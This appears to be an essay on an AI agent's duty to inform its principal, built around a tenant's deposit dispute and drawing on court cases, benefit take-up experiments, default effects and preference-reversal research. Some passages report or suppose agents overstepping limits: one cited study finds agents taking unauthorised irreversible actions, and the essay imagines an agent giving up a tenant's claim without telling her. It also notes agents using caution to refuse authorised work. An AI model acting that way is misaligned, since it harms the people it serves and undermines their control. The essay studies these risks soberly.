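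British law has imposed a narrower duty on employers. In *Scally and Others v Southern Health and Social Services Board and Another*, four health-service doctors had a right to buy extra years of pension. The judge found that none had known about it and that each would probably have used it. The House of Lords held that the employer had to take reasonable steps to bring the right to their attention, as Thompsons' *The implied duty of good faith and pension rights* explains. According to Gowling WLG's *Should employers inform employees about pension*, this duty exists only in very specific circumstances. For example, the contract must have been negotiated with a union or similar body, and the benefit must depend on the employee taking action.

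### Where courts have found no duty to speak

Some American judges think the pension cases can easily go too far. The First Circuit's *Watson v. Deaconess Waltham Hospital* (2002) concerned an addictions counsellor, Larkin Watson, who moved from part-time to full-time work in 1993. The change automatically gave him long-term disability insurance, but he said nobody told him. In 1996, when he had heart trouble, his supervisor suggested shorter hours. He believed he had asked the personnel office how this would affect his medical and dental cover, but he did not ask about disability insurance. He lost that insurance when he went below 36 hours a week. Three years later he was totally disabled, and the insurer turned him down.

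Watson lost in court as well. The First Circuit held that a fiduciary must volunteer information only if it has a particular reason to know that silence would do harm, and generally need not offer unrequested advice about each person's circumstances. The personnel staff had no reason to expect that Watson would become totally disabled or to think that he was unaware of the insurance. The judges also worried about cost, since employers who had to study every employee's situation might stop offering benefits. They noted that Watson could have gone to the hospital's annual benefits fair or asked for a full list of his benefits. But Sedley's objection applies here too, because a man who does not know that he is missing something has little reason to ask for the list.

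On the facts, the tenant's agent resembles Krohn's hospital more than Watson's. It works for one person and has her correspondence. Once it has searched the deposit schemes, it has evidence that she may have a claim and no sign that she knows about it. The cost argument is also much weaker for software that can study her circumstances in seconds. Even Watson's hospital has since found a cheap remedy, which is to send every employee who moves between part-time and full-time work a letter explaining any change in benefits.

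A client can also waive the duty by agreement, at least in some states. In *Kohler v. Polsky*, a 2023 New York decision, an injured worker had hired lawyers for his workers' compensation claim under an agreement that excluded any other claim arising from the accident. He later sued them for not telling him that he might have good claims against third parties, and the court dismissed the case because the agreement did not cover that advice.

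The Wisconsin Court of Appeals took the same approach in *Michael Freude v. Jeffrey M. Berzowski* (2024). Michael Freude, a security guard, slipped on a wet floor at a Nestle site in April 2015. He signed an agreement hiring a law firm "solely to prosecute a worker's compensation claim". It added that the firm was not acting against third parties and would need a separate fee arrangement to do so. The firm withdrew in December 2017 without mentioning a claim against Nestle or the cleaning company, and Freude discovered one only after it was too late to bring it.

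Two of the three judges found for the firm. They distinguished *Nichols v. Keller* because nothing suggested the lawyers in that case had ever mentioned third-party claims, whereas Freude's agreement named such claims and excluded them. They thought Freude's argument might have been stronger if the agreement had only listed what the firm would do.

Judge Grogan dissented, and her argument is the better guide for AI agents. She agreed that the firm had no duty to investigate or bring other claims. But she argued that "sharing information with a client about the possible existence of a claim" is not the same as suing someone, and that if the firm had come across evidence of a claim, it should have passed it on before it left. Freude could reasonably have taken the clause about a separate fee to mean that the firm would tell him if it found anything, so when it said nothing, he had reason to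 assume there was nothing to find.

### Terms of service that narrow the agent's task

The company behind the tenant's agent could state in its terms of service that the agent negotiates on the user's instructions and does not advise her on her rights. The agent and its maker may have no duty to inform her at all, but if either does, the New York and Wisconsin decisions suggest that a clear exclusion could defeat it.

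But the Wisconsin Court of Appeals had a stronger agreement in front of it than most terms of service. Freude signed a short document about one injury, and his lawyers conceded that it was valid and developed no argument that he had not understood it. The document also told him that claims against third parties were a possibility. A general clause disclaiming legal advice, which the tenant accepted with a click months before she moved out, would tell her nothing about deposits. (Even Freude could not remember anything about the signing, and his document was only two pages long.)

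People can arrange help with what a narrow task leaves out only if they know about it. If a removal firm tells the tenant that it does not move pianos, she can hire someone else for the piano, but if her agent's terms exclude advice on statutory compensation, she will not know to look for it elsewhere because she has never heard of the claim.

A company that wants to keep the task narrow could have the agent tell the tenant about that limit when it matters, in the message that passes on the landlord's offer. The agent might say that it has not checked whether she is owed more and that the deposit scheme or Citizens Advice could help her find out. The court in *Nichols v. Keller* expected something similar of a lawyer hired for a limited job, who should warn the client that there may be other remedies and that the client should consult someone else about them.

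Judge Grogan's rule would require more once the agent had found something. If it opened an old email while looking for the landlord's address and saw that he had never registered the deposit, it would have to tell the tenant. But a company could avoid this duty by building an agent that never looks. A rule for agents should therefore probably also cover facts that a quick, easy search would have found, which goes further than Judge Grogan was willing to go for lawyers.

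### Whether telling is enough

These cases mostly assume that a person who learns about a right can use it. Researchers have tested a close version of this assumption by contacting people who seemed to qualify for public benefits but had not claimed them.

Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019), in *Take-Up and Targeting*, studied SNAP, the American programme that helps people on low incomes buy food. Only 41% of eligible older people were enrolled in 2013, according to J-PAL's *SNAP Take-Up Evaluation*. The sample was 31,888 Pennsylvania households, each with someone aged 60 or over who had public health insurance for people on low incomes but was not in SNAP (J-PAL, *The Impact of Informational Mailings on SNAP Enrollment in the United States*). The researchers randomly assigned people to be told nothing, to be told that they were likely to qualify, or to be told this and offered help with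 the application.

Over the next nine months, 6% of the people who heard nothing enrolled, compared with 11% of those who got only the information and 18% of those who were also offered help. People who enrolled because of the experiment received benefits worth an average of $1,300 a year, according to *SNAP Take-up and Targeting*, a summary by Benefits Data Trust, the nonprofit that gave the help over the phone.

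Telling people therefore raised enrollment, and offering help added slightly more than the information had. Enrollment was 11% with information alone and 18% with help as well, so about seven in every hundred people would have enrolled with help but did not when they had only the information. Presumably they wanted the money and something about applying stopped them. If the agent tells the tenant about her claim and she doesn't reply, it therefore shouldn't conclude that she has decided to let the claim go.

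*Take-up of Social Benefits* (Castell, Gurgand and colleagues, 2025) reports a starker result from two nationwide experiments with job seekers in France, covering 15 benefits. In the first, half of the 60,000 job seekers received an invitation to an hour-long meeting, in person or by phone, with a social worker who would check what they qualified for and help them apply. In the second, half of the 40,000 job seekers received an email with a link to an official website that calculated their benefits.

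| | Invitation to a meeting | Email with a link to the calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Who used it | 21% attended a meeting | 67% clicked, and 18% completed a calculation at once |
| Effect on new benefits | Attending raised the chance of getting one by 29% within six months | Small and not statistically significant |

The share of people who completed a calculation was close to the share who attended a meeting, so low use of the website does not explain the difference. Castell and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle was the work of applying. Their best evidence comes from comparing the types of benefit covered in the meetings. Social workers could start an application on the spot for family, housing and income benefits, and people received more of these. For health benefits, which a different agency ran, the social workers could only explain how to apply, and the meetings had no effect.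 The meetings also had a larger effect on benefits with complicated forms.

The researchers acknowledge another possible explanation, that people learned more from a social worker than from a website. The two experiments also took place a year apart. But a study of American student aid by Bettinger and others, which they summarise, tested both treatments in one experiment and also found that information raised applications only when it came with personal help.

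Better wording sometimes leads more people to claim benefits. Bhargava and Manoli sent different versions of a letter about an American tax credit and found that simple, prominent information raised claims the most. Linos and others tried similar letters on people filing taxes for the first time and found no effect, according to the same summary.

The agent should do more than send the tenant a paragraph about deposit law. It could attach a claim completed with her dates and photographs, so that accepting takes her no more effort than declining. The French job seekers had to answer a call and attend a meeting before anyone helped them, and those least likely to attend had the most to gain. Castell and colleagues estimate that a meeting would have raised the chance of receiving an income benefit by 19 percentage points among people who stayed away, compared with 7 points among those who came.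 Finkelstein and Notowidigdo also found that the people who enrolled because of their letters were better off and healthier than those who enrolled without them. An agent that already has the tenant's documents and her authority can prepare the claim without waiting for her to seek help.

These experiments counted benefits and did not measure whether people got what they wanted. Nearly everyone who qualifies for free money wants it, but a deposit dispute has an opponent and may last for months, so a larger share of tenants might understand the offer, have all the help they need, and still say no.

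### Too much information

Lord Eassie, one of the Scottish judges in Montgomery's case, thought that too much information might only confuse or alarm a patient, and that experienced doctors should decide how much to say. He had a point, since a tenant who receives four pages on the Housing Act may read none of them.

The UK Supreme Court recognised the same danger but disagreed about the remedy. It held that a doctor does not fulfil the duty by bombarding a patient with technical details she cannot be expected to grasp, "let alone by routinely demanding her signature on a consent form". The doctor has to talk with the patient and make sure that she understands. The judges rejected the complaint that consultations are too short for this, replying that professional guidance had required something similar for years and that a legal duty would make even hurried doctors pause. An AI agent can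 take as long as the conversation needs, although the tenant may be in a hurry.

The tenant example shows how much depends on her understanding. Suppose the agent has confirmed that she has a valid claim and tells her so, and that she takes it in with probability t. If she does, she decides correctly, which at even odds that she would dispute the offer is worth 150, as before. If she skims the message and still thinks that she has no claim, she approves the settlement whatever her wishes are, which is worth −200. Telling her and obeying her answer is therefore worth

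150t − 200(1 − t) = 350t − 200

Telling the tenant and then acting on her yes is better than waiting only if t, the chance that the agent's message corrects her mistake about the law, is above about 57%. In Kim's study, the company manual changed the minds of only 26% of the workers who had the law wrong. If the agent's message worked no better than that, telling her and acting on her yes would be worth −109, even though the agent had disclosed everything and she had agreed.

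The agent should therefore check that she has understood before it acts on a yes. It could ask her to confirm a statement that makes sense only if she has understood, such as that she is happy to give up a claim that might be worth three times her deposit. A person who has misread the message will probably hesitate before confirming it.

The agent can also reduce the amount the tenant has to read by applying the limit in *Nichols v. Keller*, which excludes every alternative that the client could safely overlook. That leaves perhaps four facts to tell her: that the landlord seems not to have protected the deposit, roughly how much she could claim, how long it might take, and how likely she is to win. The agent can explain the statute and the procedure when she asks.

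An explanation can be too brief to inform the principal, as an exchange in the *Montgomery* trial illustrates. A lawyer for the health board described an imaginary consultation in which the doctor says that the baby is largish and that there are risks, but that she thinks they should try for a vaginal delivery. He asked one of Montgomery's own experts whether the expert could criticise that. The expert said he could go along with it, provided the doctor then asked, "Are you happy with that decision?" A patient told only that "there are risks" would have been in much the same position as a tenant whose agent asks "shall I accept?"

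Some people would rather trust their adviser. The exception for patients who do not want to discuss risks covers them, and an agent can respect the same wish once it has told the principal what kind of thing she would be missing. It could say, "I think you may be owed several hundred pounds more. Do you want the details, or shall I just decide?" She can read that in five seconds and still hand over the decision.

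### Whether telling steers her choice

McLellan stayed silent because she thought the information would change what her patients chose. Gerald Mason, one of the health board's experts, also said that a warning would make most women request a caesarean. Their worry is a serious one, because a vivid description of a rare disaster can frighten someone out of a sensible plan. An agent that mentions "three times your deposit" could similarly persuade a contented tenant to spend two months arguing.

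The court replied that a doctor who thinks one option better should explain why, after making sure that the patient knows the case for and against each. McLellan was free to recommend a vaginal delivery. To get damages, Montgomery had to show that a warning would have changed her decision, and the judges relied on McLellan's own statement that any diabetic patient would have requested a caesarean in finding that it would have. If an expert expects a fact to change nearly everyone's mind, that is about the best possible evidence that the fact is material.

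In a separate opinion, Lady Hale questioned whether McLellan's view of mothers' interests was a medical one. It seemed to her more like a belief that vaginal birth is morally preferable. A patient may or may not share that belief and accept the risks, and a medical degree does not settle the matter. An agent that kept quiet about a claim because disputes are stressful would be making the same kind of judgement about the tenant's life.

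Saying nothing also influences the principal's decision. A tenant who isn't told about the claim will almost certainly accept the offer, so an agent that stays silent to avoid influencing her has pushed her towards the result the landlord prefers.

This leaves a narrower worry about which facts the agent selects and how it presents them. Lord Diplock argued in *Sidaway* that mentioning risks can only put a patient off the treatment she needs. That is true if the doctor lists the risks of only one option. Lady Hale answered that nobody can assess a procedure without considering its alternatives. Krohn's case shows the harm in leaving out an alternative, since the hospital's assistant spoke well of the car insurance and never mentioned the scheme that would have paid until Krohn was 65. The tenant's agent should therefore describe the delay and the chance of losing in the same message as the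 money.

It is unclear how much the presentation matters in practice. Castell and colleagues randomly varied the letters that invited people to meetings. Some letters included a leaflet about benefits, and others included stories meant to reduce the shame of claiming them. Neither addition made people more likely to attend or to claim. But interviews suggested that people did not remember the leaflets, so this is only weak evidence that wording is harmless. An agent that knows the tenant's habits and can answer her doubts one by one is likely to influence her more than a leaflet.

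## The case for a conservative default

In most of the calculations so far, waiting was worth 0, and the other options were often no better, or only slightly better. When an agent can trust neither its guess about what the tenant wants nor her answer, it could choose an action whose worst result she could tolerate and later undo.

The best argument for waiting is that the agent may learn more later. If it leaves the offer open today and the user reads its message tomorrow, it can still get her the full 180 that a well-informed choice is worth, minus the loss from the delay. If it accepts today, for an expected −100, nothing it learns tomorrow will help her. Waiting is therefore worth more than 0 whenever the agent has a fair chance of finding out more.

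A fixed rule also works when the agent's probability estimates are poor. An agent that calculates the value of asking a question has to know how unsure it is, and Tang and colleagues found that recent models often cannot tell which missing facts matter. A rule against giving up a claim without the principal's informed consent protects her even if the agent is overconfident. She can also check afterwards whether the agent followed the rule, which is much harder if the agent relied on unrecorded probabilities.

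### Four meanings of caution

People who recommend a conservative default may have quite different actions in mind.

| Meaning | What the agent does about the landlord's offer |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | Leaves the email unanswered |
| Keep every claim alive | Finds the deadlines, files in time and signs nothing that gives up a claim |
| Do what most informed people would choose | Accepts if most tenants who knew the law would let such a sum go, and otherwise disputes |
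| Do what the law presumes | Asks the landlord to justify the deduction, but does not sue for compensation |

An agent that followed the law's starting point would object to a cleaning bill taken out of a tenant's deposit, because the landlord has to justify keeping her money. But it would not pursue compensation for an unprotected deposit, which a tenant gets only if she goes to court. That claim is the larger of the two, and the one she has never heard of.

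Copying the informed majority is easy when the agent is choosing a washing machine, because many customers have compared and reviewed the models. It is harder for deposits, because tenants who know the law may be unusually discontented. This default also fails anyone in the minority. If most informed tenants would give up £50, the agent will give it up for a tenant who badly needs it.

Doing nothing is the only version that requires no knowledge of the law or of other tenants, which makes it tempting for developers. (Some proposed training objectives for AI systems have the same weakness, because a system can satisfy them by doing nothing at all.)

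### How the law builds in caution

The law protects some rights even after a person has accepted a bad deal. *Article 15 Exclusion of waiver*, part of the rules on compensation for disrupted flights that Britain kept after leaving the EU, bars an airline from using its contract to limit what it owes passengers. A passenger who accepted too little because she was not correctly informed of her rights can still take legal action for the rest.

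If deposit law had the same clause, a tenant whose agent accepted the landlord's offer could undo the mistake, but only after discovering it. A passenger who took a voucher and never heard about the compensation rules will not get the extra money they are entitled to.

If the principal cannot give up a right, she also cannot trade it for money. A landlord who knew that the tenant could come back for more would have less reason to pay extra to settle quickly, which would hurt a tenant who wanted a quick settlement. The air passenger rule limits this problem by tying the extra claim to the passenger's ignorance of her rights, so an airline that wants a settlement to last has a reason to inform her properly before she accepts it.

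American law on powers of attorney restricts the agent. A power of attorney is a document in which one person authorises another to manage her affairs. Utah's version of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model law for American states, allows the agent to perform some acts only if the document expressly permits them. These include making gifts, creating or ending a trust, changing who will receive a benefit, and delegating the agent's authority to someone else, according to LegalFix's *Authority that requires specific grant* (2019). The same rule now has a new number in the Utah Code (Counsel Stack, *Authority that requires specific grant*, 2026).

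A Maine Legislature document on the model law explains that third parties such as banks generally have to accept the agent's authority and need not investigate what the agent is doing. The Act therefore protects the principal earlier, by making it harder to grant powers that could use up her property or change her estate plan.

The tenant's landlord is just as unlikely to check what she authorised her software to do. Settling an ordinary money claim is not on Utah's list, so the statute would not help her, but designers could copy its method. An instruction to "get it sorted out" would then let the agent write letters, negotiate and file forms, but not sign away a claim. The restriction on delegating would also suit AI agents, because one agent can easily pass part of a task to another that the principal has never heard of.

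Benavoli and colleagues propose a stronger restriction for shutdown commands, under which a machine would rank obeying the command above any amount of success at its task. A ranking like this would be too rigid for claims, because the agent would refuse to give up a £2 claim even if the landlord offered the tenant £500 to end the matter.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2016) requires a firm that gives investment advice to find out the client's objectives, her tolerance for risk, whether she could afford the losses, and whether she knows enough to understand the risks. If the firm doesn't get this information, it must not recommend an investment. If it has the information but nothing suits her, it must not recommend anything or trade for her. The UK version has the same two rules.

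A firm that uses an automated system remains fully responsible for this assessment, whereas the law on AI agents generally treats the software as the user's tool. The firm may rely on what the client tells it unless it knows, or ought to know, that the information is plainly out of date, inaccurate or incomplete. By that standard, an agent that had just discovered that the tenant's deposit was unprotected could not rely on her earlier "yes, take the money", because it would know that she had left out the most important fact.

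The rules are softer for firms that give no advice. If a client gives such a firm too little information to judge whether she understands a product, the firm warns her and may still proceed if she asks it to. The tenant never ordered her agent to accept the offer, though the company behind it could argue that its software merely carries out her orders. An agent that accepts because she said "get it sorted out" is deciding for her, much as a portfolio manager decides what to buy, and portfolio managers have to follow the stricter rules.

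### Minimax regret

Decision theorists have several rules for choosing without probabilities. One is minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. An act's regret is how far its result falls short of the best result available in the same circumstances, and the rule is to choose the act whose largest possible regret is smallest.

In the tenant example, getting the landlord's money now is worth 300. Losing a valid claim she would have pursued is worth −1,000, so accepting in that case is worth 300 − 1,000 = −700, as before. Now suppose the claim has a deadline, and filing it is worth −50 to her because of the paperwork and ill will but leaves the landlord's offer open.

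| | She has a claim and would pursue it | She has no claim, or would not pursue it | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the offer | −700 (regret 650) | 300 (regret 0) | 650 |
| Do nothing and miss the deadline | −1,000 (regret 950) | 0 (regret 300) | 950 |
| File the claim | −50 (regret 0) | −50 (regret 350) | 350 |

Under minimax regret, filing ranks first and doing nothing ranks last. If there were no deadline, doing nothing would be worth 0 in both columns. Its largest regret would be 300, compared with 350 for filing and 700 for accepting, so it would rank first. An approaching deadline alone can therefore change the most cautious action from doing nothing to filing a formal claim.

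Minimax regret is less cautious than a rule that considers only the worst result. If accepting an offer could cost the tenant at most 100 and might gain her 300, an agent following a worst-case rule would do nothing. An agent using minimax regret would accept, because the most she could regret is 100, while doing nothing might mean missing a gain of 300.

The main weakness of minimax regret is that it doesn't take into account how likely each case is. Suppose the agent had good reason to be 95% sure that the tenant has no claim or would not pursue one. Accepting would then be worth 0.95 × 300 − 0.05 × 700 = 250 on average, and filing would still be worth −50, but an agent following minimax regret would file anyway. Filing has the higher expected value only if the chance that she has a claim and would pursue it is above 35%. Minimax regret makes sense when the agent has almost no idea what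 that chance is, but an agent that has read ten years of her emails should use what it has learned.

The recommendation also depends on which acts the agent considers. Without the row for filing, accepting gives the better result in both columns and has zero regret. An agent that had no information about the dispute service would therefore accept the offer, and the rule would not reveal that an option was missing.

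### How often the default becomes the outcome

A default can decide what happens to many people, even though its designer may intend it only for doubtful cases. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied an American company that began to enrol new employees in its retirement plan unless they opted out. Of the employees hired under this policy, 86% took part, compared with 49% of those hired the year before, who had to sign up.

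Many of the new participants also kept the company's defaults, a contribution of 3% of pay and a low-risk money market fund. Few earlier employees had chosen that combination, and some of the new ones would probably have saved more if the company had left the choice to them. Someone who leaves her money in a low-risk fund for decades will probably retire with less, even though the fund may look like the careful option.

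Britain later required employers to enrol staff in pensions automatically. Cribb and Emmerson (2016) estimated in *What happens when employers are obliged to nudge?* that this raised membership among eligible private-sector employees by 37 percentage points, to 88%.

A default can put nearly everyone in a plan without having much effect on what they retire with. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) examined nine American plans and found that, after allowing for people who change jobs or withdraw their money, automatic enrolment raised saving by only 0.6% of income in the long run.

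Researchers disagree about how far these results generalise. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies of defaults and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, which is large for behavioural research, though the studies varied widely. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) combined more than 200 studies of defaults and other small changes to how people encounter a choice, and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations.

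But researchers and journals are more likely to publish striking results than disappointing ones. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) corrected for this, and the average effect in the Mertens data fell to 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. That average covers reminders, labels and other nudges as well as defaults, so it doesn't show that defaults are powerless. It does mean that nobody should quote the uncorrected averages as though they applied to any default. The pension results are more convincing because they cover whole workforces and the change in membership was so large.

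The tenant's default could easily be stickier than a pension plan's. An employee can see the deduction on her payslip, whereas the tenant might never learn that her agent left an email unanswered. If the agent tells her it will file a claim unless she objects, she may take this as advice. Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults had larger effects when people saw them as recommendations. Her failure to object would then be poor evidence of whether she wants a dispute, as her earlier silence was.

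### Agents that can act, ask or step back

In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) compared cautious and bold actions from the same starting point. They paused AI agents at 1,036 moments in simulated tasks and copied each situation to try every kind of next step possible there. The kinds were asking the user, searching without changing anything, making a reversible change, and making an irreversible one. The agent then finished the task in its usual way. The score rose with success and fell when the agent bothered the user or took an irreversible action without permission.

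The researchers also scored rules that always chose the same kind of step, and compared them with the single kind that had worked best in each test.

| Fixed rule | Score relative to the best single kind of step |
|---|---|
| Always search | −0.007 |
| Always make a reversible change | −0.039 |
| Always ask | −0.165 |
| Always commit irreversibly | −0.210 |

Looking things up was almost as good as the best fixed rule, and asking every time was nearly as bad as always committing. This supports a default of investigating first and changing nothing much more than it supports referring every doubt to the user.

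A careful first step did not make the rest of a task safe, however. Agents took an unauthorised irreversible action in 4.3% of runs that began with a question and 4.8% of those that began with a search, compared with 3.7% of those that began with an irreversible commitment. The situations differed, since committing was possible at far fewer of the moments. After the first step, nothing stopped the agent from acting rashly. If the tenant's agent must not surrender her claim, that restriction has to last until she lifts it.

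Liu and colleagues also trained a controller to choose the agent's next step. It made results worse when used throughout a task. When it returned control to the agent after choosing the same kind of step three times in a row, average scores on unfamiliar tasks rose by between 0.02 and 0.06, but unauthorised irreversible actions became more common in every evaluation that reported them. The researchers describe this as a result about competence, not safety. Their agents ran on small models, and the score treated an unauthorised irreversible action as no worse than a failed task. That would be far too lenient when such an action could lose someone a claim.

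The right cautious action may also depend on why the agent is unsure. The home assistants that An and colleagues imagine would ask a question if a prediction were based mainly on other people's habits, and would wait briefly if a sensor were faulty. An and colleagues have not tested this, but they point to a heating and ventilation controller that rejects plans that are too uncertain. If no plan is left, it switches to a simpler controller known to be reliable.

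The tenant's agent cannot safely put off dealing with the landlord's email indefinitely, whereas a building can run on its fallback controller for weeks without much harm.

### When waiting loses the claim

The main objection to a conservative default is that doing nothing also has consequences. Deadlines pass, and people lose money they could have had. Krohn and Freude both ran out of time to claim, and the eligible Pennsylvanians who never enrolled in the food programme went without its benefits each year.

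The legal rules on waivers, express powers and suitability would not have helped in these cases, because they prevent harmful actions but do not require useful ones. An adviser who lacks information about a client and recommends nothing has followed the suitability rules, even if inflation reduces the value of the client's savings for the next ten years.

Defenders of the conservative default can answer that the agent should preserve the claim instead of doing nothing. The agent could tell the landlord that the tenant is considering his offer and is not giving up any rights, and tell the tenant what it has found. If she has not replied as the deadline approaches, it could file a claim that she can withdraw later. It makes sense to send the holding reply first because it takes almost no effort, while a formal claim is more of a burden on her and may be unnecessary if she answers in time.

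Filing has drawbacks, though. The landlord may respond by claiming more, as some renters in Generation Rent's survey feared. A tenant who needs a reference for her next flat may have good reason not to annoy him this month. She can withdraw a claim, but he will still know she made it. The agent should also check whether using one procedure rules out another, since the filing is meant to keep her options open.

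The landlord could also offer the money only until Friday. If she has not replied by then, the agent has to choose between the offer and the claim, and it should usually let the offer lapse. The landlord will still have to return whatever part of the deposit he cannot justify keeping, so she loses time and a convenient settlement but not her right to the money. If the agent accepts the offer in full settlement, she may never recover the rest. Accepting could be the better choice if the landlord were about to go bankrupt, or if she needed the cash for next week's rent.

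A default that works well for one tenant may cause trouble if everyone's agent adopts it. Formal disputes are rare now, but if agents filed a protective claim in every doubtful case, the deposit schemes might need far more staff, and tenants with serious disputes might wait longer. A minimum sum for claims would help, as would a cheap way to register a possible claim without starting a dispute. The schemes could set up such a register more easily than any single agent could.

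### Who should choose the default

An action that is cautious for one party may burden another. In an example from Benavoli and colleagues, an online retailer that doubts a refund request can pay, refuse, or ask the customer to return the product for inspection. Asking for the product back is the cautious option for the retailer, but a customer who has told the truth about a broken kettle then has to pack it up and wait for her money.

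Developers will set most defaults unless someone stops them, and their interests differ from the tenant's. A company may worry more about complaints over a dispute its agent started than about a claim its users never discover. Such a company would prefer an agent that does nothing, and an agent can use caution as an excuse to refuse work the principal has clearly authorised. A company that also sells software to landlords has a further reason to prefer tenants who don't pursue claims.

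The principal could choose the setting herself, for example by telling the agent to preserve any claim above £200 and drop smaller ones, even if she doesn't know which claims she has. Similarly, An and colleagues suggest that an assistant for a household whose members want different things should follow a rule they agreed on earlier. But most people will probably keep the original setting, so whoever chose it will have decided for them. A tenant who has never had a dispute may also have little idea how much correspondence and ill feeling she would accept for £200.

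That leaves a strong case for public rules on the most serious decisions. Lawmakers can weigh the interests of tenants, landlords and the schemes together, and voters can remove lawmakers from office. But lawmakers can also be slow and open to lobbying. Mulder (2026) reports in *EU Friday* that in November 2026 the European Parliament passed the regulation half of a package to protect small investors but rejected the accompanying directive. The directive would have required fund managers to prove that they offer value for money, and the fund industry's association had asked MEPs to vote against it. Rhein-Zeitung's *EU-Parlament stimmt gegen neue Schutzregeln für Kleinanleger* (2026) describes objections that the rules meant too much bureaucracy and that they gave too little protection.

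Public rules therefore work best as a minimum. A law could forbid an agent from giving up a substantial legal claim unless the principal knows about the claim and agrees to give it up, and could require the agent to take inexpensive steps to keep the claim from expiring. Developers could choose the defaults for small, reversible matters, such as which washing machine to order, provided they publish them. The tenant should still be able to take the landlord's money today if she knows about the larger claim and prefers the cash.

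## Whether the principal has a settled preference to discover

An agent that infers or asks what the tenant wants assumes that she already has a preference. If she does, inferring and asking are two ways of measuring it, and the agent can use whichever is more accurate for the effort it takes. But if she forms a preference only when somebody presents her with the choice, the agent helps create the preference it is trying to measure.

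Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* describes three possibilities. People may have existing preferences but report them with some error, as they might report a temperature. They may know their preferences directly, as they know the multiplication table, which is what most assistance games assume. Or they may construct their preferences while answering the question. Slovic thinks the evidence favours construction when a decision is important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, and a deposit dispute is all of these for most tenants.

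### Bets that people choose one way and price another

If a person already has a preference before being asked, two equivalent ways of asking about it should give the same ranking. *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) tested this on 173 students. Each student chose between paired bets that were worth about the same on average. One bet in a typical pair offered a 99% chance of winning $4, and the other a 33% chance of winning $16, with a small loss otherwise. About an hour later, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

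Of the 173 students, 127 (73%) put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one, even though a student who prefers the safer bet should want more money for it.

Nobody gambled in that experiment, so the students might have been careless. Lichtenstein and Slovic therefore ran another with 14 students, who got individual instruction, several chances to reconsider, and real winnings. Six reversed every time they had chosen the safer bet, and five more sometimes did.

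Lichtenstein and Slovic also interviewed 11 students about their answers. One had three times chosen a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points over an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600, yet his final prices were 400 for the first bet and 550 for the second. An experimenter could sell him the second bet for 550 points, swap it for the first, which he prefers, and buy the first back for 400. The experimenter would then own both bets again, have gained 150 of his points, and be able to repeat the trades. Six of the students changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only when they saw these trades, and two insisted that their answers reflected how they felt.

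The effect also appeared among gamblers using their own money. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) reports a version played in a Las Vegas casino by 44 customers, several of them professional dealers. When the bets were favourable, players chose the safer bet 229 times, then priced the riskier bet higher in 185 of those cases (81%).

Preference reversals probably happen because people who set a price for a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it down too little. When they choose between bets, they have no such starting point and pay more attention to the odds. The units of the question therefore matter. Slovic describes an experiment in which reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like restaurant dinners instead of cash. *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals* (Collins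 and James, 2015) found fewer reversals when people valued a bet by naming a probability instead of a sum of money.

Slovic describes another experiment in which the effect occurred without risk. People considered two payments, $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years. When asked to choose, 74% took the earlier payment, but when asked how much cash today would be as good as each, 75% put a higher value on the later one.

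The tenant faces a similar trade between money and time. If the agent asks what extra sum would make a two-month wait worthwhile, she might say £200. If it asks whether she would like £300 now or £550 in two months, she might take the £300, even though waiting would bring her £250 more. Slovic points out that the experiments give no reason to favour either answer as her real preference.

### Whether experience settles preferences

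Many economists doubted these results. David Grether and Charles Plott listed 13 possible flaws, including that psychologists had run the experiments, and designed their own study to discredit the work. Slovic recounts that, to their surprise, the reversals persisted.

A better reply is that people work out what they want with practice. In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Grether and Cox (1996) had people price bets in repeated auctions with immediate feedback. After five repetitions, their prices generally agreed with their choices. Another team put people through the kind of trades described above, so that each inconsistency lost them money, and they soon became consistent. But Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) remark in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* that few people meet such trades outside a confidence trick.

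Loomes and colleagues ran their own auctions, in which 175 people priced two bets over six rounds. In the first round of selling, 49 people chose the safer bet but priced the riskier one higher, and in the sixth round 42 did. When people stated buying prices instead, the number went from 39 to 41, so practice made very little difference in either case.

Earlier experiments may have looked more encouraging because some of the apparent learning was imitation. People in repeated auctions, including Grether and Cox's, tend to move their prices towards the ones they have just seen, even when other people's prices contain no information about what the bet is worth to them. A tenant who hears what other tenants settled for might similarly adopt their figure as her own.

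More ordinary kinds of experience seem to help people form stable preferences. In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) had 84 students earn points by listening to unpleasant noises, which few people have firm views about. Some students first read descriptions of the noises, some also heard them, and others chose between pairs. Preferences stabilised fastest among those whose choices involved real trade-offs, such as a louder noise for more points. They conclude that people construct preferences when they are new to something and develop stable ones with experience. A parent who has spent two years lifting a heavy pushchair onto buses knows whether they want a light one or a sturdy one, while a couple buying their first may not.

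The marketing scholar Itamar Simonson went further in defence of stable preferences. According to *The Synthesis of Preference*, a commentary on his work, he argued that researchers had exaggerated the role of preference construction by choosing methods likely to produce it, and that inherent preferences are common and important. *Preference construction and preference stability* replies that theories of construction already allow for stable preferences, and that Simonson never made clear what an inherent preference is.

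The tenant could easily have settled preferences about some things and not others. She may have known for years that she hates quarrels, and she knows whether she can pay next month's rent. But she may have no view on how much quarrelling she would put up with for £400, because she has never had to decide and tenants move out too rarely to get much practice.

### Helping someone who is still finding out

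In an intermediate case, the principal has a preference but has not discovered it yet. Chan and colleagues model this with their assistive multi-armed bandit. In a multi-armed bandit problem, someone chooses repeatedly among options whose average payoffs she doesn't know, so each try gives her a payoff and some information about that option.

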